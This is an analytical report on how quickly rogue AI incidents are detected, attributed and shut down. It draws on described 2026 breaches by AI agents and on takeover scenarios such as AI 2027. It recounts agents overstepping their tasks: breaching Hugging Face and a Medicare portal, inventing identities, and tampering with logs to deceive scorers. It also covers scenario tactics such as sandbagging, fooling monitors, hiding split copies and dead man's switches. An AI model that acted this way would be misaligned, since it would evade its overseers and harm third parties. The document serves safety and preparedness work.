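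Most stories skip the step between a safety team finding something alarming and the chief executive learning of it. For planning purposes, the detection lag should run until someone with the power to stop the AI understands that there is a reason to. Better sensors would have shortened that lag only a little for OpenAI in June, because the sensor worked. A rule requiring staff to stop any run that produced such an alert would have applied two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

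### Knowing that it was an AI and knowing whose it was

Hugging Face identified the kind of attacker quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. The company used AI tools to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and it estimated that they did in hours what would usually take days. It lost some time first because the commercial models it tried refused to process records full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face finished the work with a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

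Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it, and the notice leaves open whether the attacker used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework was responsible. So it took at most three days after the last recovered action to establish that an AI had carried out the attack, and four more to establish whose AI it was.

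Attribution came partly by luck. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the breach, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI computer. Hugging Face might therefore have made the connection unaided, but it was made because both companies were willing to share what they had found. A criminal group would not have contacted Hugging Face, and a foreign AI company might not have done so.

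Thousands of small actions at machine speed can reveal that an AI is responsible, but not who is running it. Even identifying the model may not help much, because its developer and operator can be different organisations. In scenarios where a rogue AI runs on a model that anybody can download, investigators could identify the developer within hours and still not know whom to contact. Attribution may never succeed in such a case, and a government would have to decide how to respond without knowing who the operator is.

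### An hour in London, three months in Canberra

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

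On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, whose model took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, also reports roughly one hour.

That hour was the response time. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took about three days. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Attribution took almost no time because the machines were AISI's own. AISI could switch off the model behind the other 17 actions without first finding or consulting its developer, Anthropic.

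The slowest case became public in Australia in September. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines, and the agent got around blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures rather than patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

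| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
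| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government then took 9 days to inform the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

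The published dates differ here too. KBIA dates the breach to 18 July, which must be a mistake, since the tabled documents and the other reports all give June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, a day before the date in the documents, perhaps because of the time difference. Many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, count 84 days from the breach to the email. The count is 83 days in a single time zone, and the higher figure seems to combine an American date for the breach with an Australian one for the email.

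Australia's own monitoring played no part in detecting or attributing the breach. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The usual order of detection and attribution was reversed. The government learned from a single email that an AI was involved and whose it was, then spent days checking that the breach was real.

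The Medicare case also shows a delay that the decision-window formula leaves out, between the owner's discovery and a public authority hearing of it. This delay hardly mattered in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. In the Medicare case, it lasted four weeks, and the warning took another nine days to reach anyone senior in Australia. A minister's decision window opens only after both delays, however quickly the company made its discovery.

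### Agents that were trying to pass a test

All these agents were working on tasks people had given them, so the incidents are evidence of how well companies and victims notice an AI that oversteps its instructions while pursuing a short-term goal. It is harder to tell whether the same organisations would notice an AI that was trying to stay free.

Such an AI would probably hide better than the agents in these incidents, which concealed things mostly to protect their test results. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the transcripts of OpenAI's agents and found a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions. The agents were trying to deceive the automated system that scored the test. AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after somebody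 challenged them, but its use of Tor triggered the alarm. An AI that feared its operator's security team would start by avoiding that team's alarms. It might even disable them. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's own monitoring tool.

The models also kept running on their operators' machines. The agents left behind accounts and stolen credentials, some of which later agents found and used, but ending the test runs ended the activity, and nobody had to search data centres for surviving copies. The operators also had records of the runs throughout. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as billions of runs. If a model had copied itself to rented servers, its developer would have had no such records of what it did there, and discovery would have depended on the victims. Of the two victims in these incidents whose systems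 the agents got into, Hugging Face noticed within days and the Australian government did not notice.

Lags could also be shorter, because an AI that multiplies has to keep finding computers and money, and each new copy is another chance for somebody to notice. OpenAI and AISI both announced closer monitoring of tests in response to these incidents, so the lags of mid-2026 may overstate how long the same behaviour would go unnoticed now.

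The known cases are a biased sample because they include only incidents that somebody found. A list drawn up in July would have missed the Medicare breach, which was already a month old. If other agents got into other systems that spring and nobody has looked through the right records, their detection lags are still growing. The typical lag is probably longer than in the published cases.

### Measured and assumed lags compared

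The table compares the real intervals with those in the stories and RAND's exercise. The Hugging Face intrusion has separate rows for the victim and the owner because their lags differ so much.

| Case | Start until recognition | Recognition until the owner is known |
|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Too late to matter | Does not arise |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Practically none | None |
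| RAND's rogue-agent exercise | Players begin with the damage visible | A week of game time |
| Hugging Face, as the victim | Hours to 2.5 days after entry | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI, as the owner | 11.5 days after internet access | None for its own runs; about a day for the link to Hugging Face |
| AISI | About 3 days | Minutes |
| Medicare portal | About 54 days, by OpenAI | None; the government heard 29 days later |

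The story in which a company discovers the escape and announces it straight away looks the least realistic. No operator in these incidents noticed the activity on the first day, understood it and told the public. The agent in the Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks while researching public spending on medicines, so an escape doesn't need superhuman cunning to stay hidden that long. This makes the first few weeks of a story like U3's easier to believe, but it doesn't make U3's months of secret preparation likely, since a much larger operation would leave many more traces.

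Nobody publicly blamed the wrong culprit in 2026. Hugging Face said it did not know which model was responsible, and the question stayed open for four days. The company could wait because it had already shut the agents out and the damage was limited. Officials would face far more pressure to name a culprit if a power grid were down, so the July incident is weak evidence that the RAND players' suspicion of China was unrealistic.

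The decision-window formula can also use the measured lags. In the Hugging Face case, twelve days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the two companies establishing whose they were. The invented lags in the earlier example also total twelve days, so a government would again have time to decide if entrenchment came on day 30 but not if it came on day 14. With the delays of the Medicare case, it would miss both deadlines by months.

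The harm a lag does depends on how fast the AI spreads during it. At the 45-day doubling time in Ånestrand's scenario, a population of rogue AIs would grow by about a fifth in twelve days, and would be about three and a half times as large after the 83 days it took OpenAI to email Services Australia. Both delays are serious, but a government could still recover from the shorter one. At the 50-minute doubling time from Palisade Research's test network, one copy would become a billion in about 25 hours if nothing impeded it. Even AISI's three-day lag, the shortest of any operator in these incidents, would then be far too long.

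## The point at which scenarios say it is too late

A three-day detection lag does little harm if people can still switch the AI off a month later. It is fatal if they can't after two days. Authors put the entrenchment point anywhere from a few days after the escape to never, and they have different things in mind when they write that it is too late. Five turn up repeatedly, often in combination:

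- The AI has too many copies to remove without closing most of the world's data centres, as in Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline*.
- The economy, the government or the military depends on the AI and can't function without it.
- The AI is so far ahead of every other system that nobody can outwit or outfight it.
- Hidden copies survive a shutdown and start up again afterwards.
- The AI controls factories, robots or weapons and no longer needs people.

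These take very different amounts of time. An AI might hide a copy of itself in an afternoon, but a robot economy takes years to build, even with a superintelligence in charge. They also call for different remedies. Closing data centres works against a large number of copies, but not if the officials responsible are unwilling to close them.

The point at which it is too late is hardest to date when an AI has hidden copies of itself. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits up its weights and stores the pieces on many household devices. A small program with access to those devices monitors the news, and when governments seem to be relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI and starts it with a prompt written in advance. A 2.5-terabyte model like Agent-2 would fit on 500 devices at five gigabytes each. The AI would run very slowly, and it would need to have collected passwords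 for all those devices beforehand. If it had, a government could appear to contain the AI in time and discover months later that it had acted too late.

### A committee vote in October 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's best model in the autumn of 2027 is Agent-4. It stays in the company's data centres rather than escaping because staying already serves its goals. OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including the company's cybersecurity and much of the work on Agent-4's successor.

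Officials do consider the possibility of an escape. In August 2027 a small group works on a contingency plan for a rogue AI, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious turns up. In September, Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been sabotaging them. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it is thinking about takeover and deception when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

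In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which hears the arguments for and against stopping. The story then splits over a committee vote that decides humanity's future. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other two members switch sides and it votes 6–4 to slow down.

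In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people regain control within weeks. OpenBrain locks the memory shared by half a million copies of Agent-4, making it hard for them to coordinate. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question earlier versions of the model in isolation and catch them contradicting one another. These contradictions provide enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. People can mostly read the thoughts of its replacement, Safer-1, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. In November the president compensates by transferring most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry.

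In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys it in November. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none appears. China, now frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the president turns them down because the United States is winning. In December, senior politicians and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. *AI 2027* calls December probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

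No one sees an attack until mid-2030, about 32 months after the committee's vote. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has almost complete autonomy, sells its services to the public and is moving into the armed forces. By the end of that year, factories it directs produce a million robots a month. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart persuade their governments to replace them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everybody with biological weapons.

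In *AI 2027*, people could still win a fight against Agent-5 at the end of 2027. They could probably pull the plug if they tried, and a footnote explains that Agent-5 prefers to wait because humans are still ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. But there is no longer any prospect of people deciding to use these advantages, because those with the power to stop Agent-5 get their advice from it, enjoy its company and see nothing wrong. The point of no return is therefore an institutional decision, made in a meeting long before any emergency that a security team could detect.

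The committee also has enough time. It has about three months between the discovery in September and the end of December, and the slowdown ending needs only a few weeks of that. The committee's difficulty is that the evidence is too weak to settle the argument. Stronger evidence comes out only after a vote to slow down, when researchers can question isolated copies. In the race ending, a faster procedure would only have led the committee to the same decision sooner.

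These dates warrant some caution because the authors admit they are guessing, from October 2027 onward, at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields. The claim that an AI could quietly win over a government is easier to defend than the claim that this would take until December.

### From one month to many years

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* starts similarly but finishes much faster. A company trains an AI called U3 in the first half of 2025, and by October U3 writes almost all of the company's code. U3 designs pathogens in simulations and gets scientists to run the remaining tests by convincing them they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's. The most important pathogen is a mould built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which natural defences would struggle to recognise. U3 releases the pathogens in June 2026 and defeats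 the remaining resistance by the end of the year.

U3 also prepares for the aftermath. It vaccinates criminal groups and cults that it can manipulate, and they help it build industry faster than the other survivors can rebuild theirs. It offers everyone else vaccines and resistant crops in exchange for surrender. Consensus-1 has to outgrow the human economy before it attacks, whereas U3 wrecks that economy and then only has to recover before the other survivors do. This accounts for much of why Consensus-1 takes years and U3 takes months.

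Clymer's plot has no obvious point of no return. Most of U3's improvement takes place on its developer's computers, so shutting those down in the spring of 2026 would have set it back a great deal, but would not have removed the escaped copies or any pathogens that already existed. Whether the shutdown would have been enough to stop U3 depends on how far its preparations had got, and nobody in the story knows about them.

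In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, everybody knows that the AI has escaped. It calls itself ALICE, runs scams, makes threats and attacks public infrastructure. Riots follow, and some people start worshipping it. By the time the government issues an executive order, about a week after the announcement, ALICE has already made its demands, and the characters suspect that it wants more computing power, money and perhaps materials for drones and robots. If they are right, ALICE isn't entrenched, because it still needs things that people can refuse to give it. The government may be in a better position than the panic suggests, provided the threats don't work.

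Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* has the shortest timetable. Clippy, the story's AI, uses its billion machines to train itself into something far more powerful and eliminates humanity within about a month of its arrival, with self-replicating nanomachines as one of its options. Governments attempt an internet lockdown when Clippy is already entrenched. Law-abiding companies comply, which causes an instant global recession, but most of the individual networks keep running and the lockdown fails to stop Clippy.

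Gwern presents the story as fiction that may "help stretch your imagination", so the month is not a forecast. The billion machines make Clippy hard to remove only if they can run it, which is doubtful. If Clippy instead depended on a few thousand data centres, a lockdown that covered them might stop it.

*AI and Leviathan* covers many years. Weak agents leak onto the internet and infect computers, much like the Morris worm, which disrupted a large part of the early internet in 1988, but they don't come close to taking over. Cyberattacks and the growing value of AI push governments to nationalise computing and telecommunications, and websites start demanding proof that their users are human. AGI arrives around 2029, and superintelligence comes much later because data and computing power are scarce. By then some states have failed, others have become police states, and strong countries are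 conquering failed neighbours. Rogue AIs are a minor factor, and humans never lose control to them. The political changes they help cause are much harder to reverse than the infections.

| Story | What makes it too late | When it becomes too late | When the harm is obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Trust and dependence, then an unmatched lead, then robot industry | Around the end of 2027 | Mid-2030 |
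| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Hidden copies, pathogens and human allies | No clear date, but before June 2026 | June 2026 |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Unclear, since the AI still needs resources | No clear date | Within about a week |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | A billion infected machines and rapid self-improvement | Within days | Within a month |
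| *AI and Leviathan* | Rogue AIs never become entrenched | Never, for the weak agents | Gradually, over years |

### Why the point could come early

In *AI 2027*, the first reason to expect early entrenchment is the speed of AI progress. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If the committee hesitates for a month, they make as much progress as would ordinarily take about four years, while the committee members' own abilities stay the same.

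People can't check work at that speed, so OpenBrain uses older models to monitor newer ones, and the gap between them keeps growing. Agent-3 can't understand how Agent-4 thinks. By the time Agent-5 arrives, two of its monitors are obsolete and the third is Agent-4, which is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. All the company's safeguards are still nominally in place, and the reports it receives from them are reassuring.

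Meanwhile, the AI is extremely useful, and nothing bad happens. The earlier warnings look more foolish each week, until people mock safety researchers. An AI that wants power benefits from this quiet period because its chances improve as it waits. It would reveal itself only once the outcome was certain. If that is right, the absence of an emergency doesn't indicate how much time is left.

Nobody can test this argument by waiting, because a loyal AI and a patient, disloyal one would both go a year without causing trouble. The argument would therefore justify suspicion of a safe system forever. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having Agent-4 make mistakes that its monitors catch. A real company would also need a way to examine a model without relying on its good behaviour. Without one, it could not tell whether it had passed the point of no return.

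### Could anyone else keep up?

The early date also assumes that nobody can match the leading AI. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds this implausible. He points out that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people seem to have no better protection against a plague than they do now.

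Buterin estimates what some defences could do against airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission 4-fold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it 3-fold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

*4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18*

An epidemic dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction in transmission would bring even measles to or below that threshold. These are rough guesses, and an AI could presumably design something worse than measles. But even imperfect defences would be useful, because an AI that already had a powerful position would take a large risk by launching any attack that was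 likely to fail in part.

Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find bugs in their programs before release, and an AI assistant loyal to its user could check what a somewhat smarter AI tells that user. In the short term, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

Buterin says his argument depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control every local defence force, be able to hack all the defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. In the race ending, these conditions have mostly failed well before 2030. AI has captured governments and the media and spread through the armed forces, and the Chinese AI, the only rival system that understood what Agent-5 was doing, has made a deal with it. Buterin therefore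 gives good reason to doubt that the 2030 attack would work in a world that still had independent defences, but much less reason to think people could recover from the situation at the end of 2027.

The remaining disagreement is about whether independent AIs would exist to run those defences. The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, has since moved some way towards Buterin's picture. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) no longer assumes a single dominant company, and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, both only one month behind it going into 2027. At Agent-4's pace in September 2027, however, a month would again equal about four years of ordinary progress. Rivals that close might be able to restrain one another, but they might also collude, or fall behind for good in a few weeks.

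### Weak rogue agents and an earlier escape

Max Harms doubts the scenario for nearly the opposite reason. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives only his own views, Harms argues that the real world would be messier and less sensible than the scenario. By August 2027, clumsy rogue agents would already be on the internet, earning money mainly by flattering people and begging. Companies would catch more capable models trying to escape, and only safety researchers would care. The alarms would be ambiguous enough that the people in charge would learn to ignore them.

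Weak rogue agents could help by giving governments a reason to prepare, as they do in *AI and Leviathan*. Harms expects them mostly to become part of the general confusion. The incidents of 2026 support each view a little. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, the habit that worries Harms. But the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches made international news, and a prime minister responded in public, so researchers are no longer the only people who care.

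Harms's other objection is that Agent-4 is too patient. *AI 2027* suggests that Agent-4 has little reason to escape while OpenBrain trusts it more every week. Harms points to the slowdown ending as a reason, since a committee might vote to shut Agent-4 down. An AI that could foresee this would take control of its own machines, copy itself elsewhere and set up a dead man's switch, which would trigger retaliation or a backup plan if the company tried to turn it off. It might then campaign for recognition as a person, and Harms can imagine India, Russia or Saudi Arabia hosting it in return for its help.

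If Agent-4 copied itself to a server abroad before October 2027, the committee's vote would matter far less. Members could vote 6–4 to slow down, shut Agent-4 off the same day and still face copies in another country. The point of no return would be the escape, which nobody had noticed. Escaping would be risky for Agent-4, though. The safety team in the story loses the argument because it has only circumstantial evidence, and finding a copy on a foreign server would give it proof.

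Harms places most of the loss of control in 2028 and thinks it is probably too late to prevent by the end of 2027, which roughly matches the timing in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* treats that point as too late because Agent-5 is superintelligent, while Harms does so because people can't coordinate well enough to stop. A country that paused alone would fall behind, and if both the United States and China paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere and continue. Better shutdown equipment would do little about that, but an enforceable worldwide moratorium might. Even a moratorium would have to begin before there was an AI that could outmanoeuvre every government.

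### Extremely costly or impossible

The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control covers both cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher separates the two. A government needs a plan for regaining control if doing so is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only work done in advance is useful.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A weak AI with little access is a nuisance. A highly capable AI is dangerous but still vulnerable during the self-exfiltration window, and becomes the worst case once it has embedded itself. A swarm of modestly capable agents spread across cloud services and household devices is hard to eradicate, and Ånestrand's rogue population is closest to this case.

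Containment becomes more disruptive as the AI spreads. The mildest measures are isolating a system or closing a single data centre. In more serious cases, governments disrupt networks and shut down whole cloud regions. In the most extreme, they cut power and industrial production, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump in disruption once the AI has spread beyond one data centre, because by then it has probably spread far beyond two or three.

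On this reading, responding to the AI in Ånestrand's scenario gets gradually more expensive. The governments in the story find closing most data centres too expensive, but a more frightened government might do it. A late response would also still help, since removing half of the copies is better than removing none.

In *AI 2027*, stopping the AI also gets harder gradually, even though the scenario refers to the last month of human control. In October 2027, stopping Agent-4 would take away OpenBrain's lead and more than two thirds of its AI's effect on research speed. In December, stopping Agent-5 would also deprive much of the government of its favourite adviser. By the end of 2028, it would mean dismantling a large part of the economy and the armed forces in the middle of an arms race, and by late 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. At some point stopping the AI goes from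 "extremely costly" to "impossible", but the political will to do it disappears first. Gwern's story has almost no gradual stage, because Clippy spreads from a single cloud machine to a billion devices within days.

The speed of spread accounts for part of this difference. If the cost of removing a rogue population is proportional to the number of copies, a government willing to pay ten times as much can act about 3.3 doublings later. With Ånestrand's doubling time of 45 days, that gives it five more months. With the 50-minute doubling time from Palisade Research's test network, it gives 2 hours and 46 minutes, which is too short for a cabinet to use.

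In early 2026, METR found that real agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, but it expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

Governments can also change the point at which stopping an AI becomes impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes physical controls that only people can operate for shutting off the energy supply, and hardware that prevents autonomous machines from running without cryptographic authorisation. A physical disconnection would still obstruct an AI that had outsmarted everyone. Such measures would be most useful against an AI like Clippy, which wins by taking over machines. They would be less useful in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where people have a working off switch in December 2027 but trust the AI too much to use it.

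## How long it takes to carry out a response

A shutdown is useful only if it takes effect in time. In the earlier example with entrenchment on day 30, officials had 15 days to decide because a shutdown took only 3 days. If it took three weeks, they would have no time to decide. Even an order given on day 12, as soon as attribution was complete, would not take effect until day 33, so a law that let a minister give the order within an hour would make no difference.

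To carry out an order, somebody has to reach the people who control the equipment and get them to cooperate, and those people have to find every machine the AI is using. The search takes longer the further the AI has spread, so the order takes longer to carry out if officials wait. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work at all if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

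### Stopping an AI at the company that runs it

A company can usually stop its own AI faster than anyone else can, since it controls the software and needs nobody's permission. AISI stopped its AI within an hour of its alert in July 2026, and OpenAI began stopping its own after about five and a half hours.

OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the June alert, but the company has since stopped requiring staff to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The decision to pause would therefore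 come about an hour after detection.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an eventual goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would take people out of this step. That could cut the hour to seconds, but only when monitoring detects the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring, tested against 40 simulated attacks over 10 trials, caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. A faster shutdown would have made no difference to those 20. The figures date from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so its current monitoring may be better.

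Restarting takes much longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, a month after the alert, many workloads for its Astra model were still waiting for stronger security. Reversing the pause took much longer than resetting a circuit-breaker should, largely because OpenAI had weaknesses to fix. Staff who expect a stop to delay research by weeks may hesitate before ordering the next one.

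Another method is to cut off an agent's access to what it needs. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account. But neither this product nor a pause at OpenAI would stop a copy already running on stolen machines with its own credentials. At the 50-minute doubling time from Palisade Research's test network, one such copy could become two or three within the hour that OpenAI allows.

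### Closing data centres

Once copies are running elsewhere, somebody has to isolate the data centres that host them. A cooperative operator can disconnect a site or switch off its machines in minutes. If the operator refuses, a government can have the electricity supplier cut the power, but large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel to run for a day or more. To shut the site down sooner, officials would probably have to send people into the building.

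On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre pushed error rates above 90% in ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and several other OpenAI products. Most recovered after about four and a half hours, and ChatGPT after nearly eight. OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but the cloud provider had to switch over to them by hand. The failure disrupted services worldwide, though one of OpenAI's text services was unaffected. A rogue AI with working copies in other regions might not stop at all if it lost one site.

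Closing many sites at once requires knowing which ones matter. Gruetzemacher points out that shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, rather than on household devices. No one has published an estimate of how long it would take to close all the large data centres in a country, let alone the world.

A licensing system could reduce the need to visit each site. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. With weekly licences, a chip could keep running for up to a week after the authority refused to renew. Daily licences would cut that to a day, but a fault in the licensing system would also stop legitimate work sooner. Countries with advanced chips would need to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and older chips without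 it would keep running.

### Switching off chosen infrastructure

In RAND's rogue-agent exercise, the attack used autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Players wanted to switch off the riskiest equipment but did not know which equipment that was. Smith and colleagues report that the players asked for a list of what to unplug and, without one, relied on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security treats as critical. The equipment belongs to many companies, some of them abroad, so officials would first have to find the owners and get their help.

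Players in all four runs thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because a software command might not work on a compromised robot. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues don't estimate how long a shutdown would take, which would be hard to do without an inventory.

Some infrastructure can already stop in seconds. Gruetzemacher cites automatic halts in US stock trading, power grids that disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal, and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. These work quickly because people installed the mechanism and chose the trigger beforehand. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, designed to leave the system disconnected if they fail. Circuit-breakers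 can also cause problems. At OpenAI, one that had paused some scheduling operations contributed to a disruption of about 30 minutes across several models.

Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation against an AI that actively resists. This is intentionally slower, because each harsher step needs approval at a higher level and officials keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The last step, cutting power and industrial production, needs the highest political authority and very strong evidence, which Gruetzemacher doubts anyone could obtain quickly. Leaders might approve such a step sooner if they expected the country to cope with it, so stocks of food and medicine could speed up a response.

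### Disconnecting the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the internet, releasing another AI to fight the rogue one, and disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice, and left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. All three have severe limits, and it is doubtful that most of them could be carried out at short notice.

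The most practical way to shut down the internet may be through the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. Even if all twelve stopped operating them at the same time, other servers would keep using stored copies of the information, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day.

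A day matters little if a rogue population doubles every 45 days, but a population that doubles every 50 minutes would double almost 29 times in that day. At either rate, an AI could store numerical IP addresses and manage without DNS lookups, which most people could not do.

Another option is to make the companies that run the internet's backbone withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Vermeer assumes this could happen quickly once the US government controlled the companies, but many are probably foreign, and gaining control of them would take the most time. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI could set up other routes through networks it controlled.

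Physically disconnecting the internet would be slower still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Cutting every connection quickly enough to be useful would be impossible, since traffic can also use satellites and private links.

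Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables is a much smaller job, and Vermeer thinks it would probably disrupt most traffic. That might be worth doing against a large model, because if connections slowed to a hundredth of their speed, copying Agent-2 would take about 69 hours instead of 42 minutes. The slowdown would do much less to hinder a small program that runs its model elsewhere.

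After any of these measures, people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet. Banks, emergency services and parts of the power system would be struggling with the same outage.

### Hunter AIs and nuclear pulses

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could fight a rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power. A "hunter/killer" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Neither exists, so neither has a known execution time, but either would have to get onto machines about as fast as the rogue AI. A hunter could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could get. However, a hunter with enough freedom to win might also escape control.

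Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralisation, after containment, because they do not immediately cut the rogue AI off from computers, networks or power. Vermeer instead suggests using the hunter first and shutting down the internet afterwards. A hunter needs working networks to spread, but so does the rogue AI, which would stay connected throughout the hunt.

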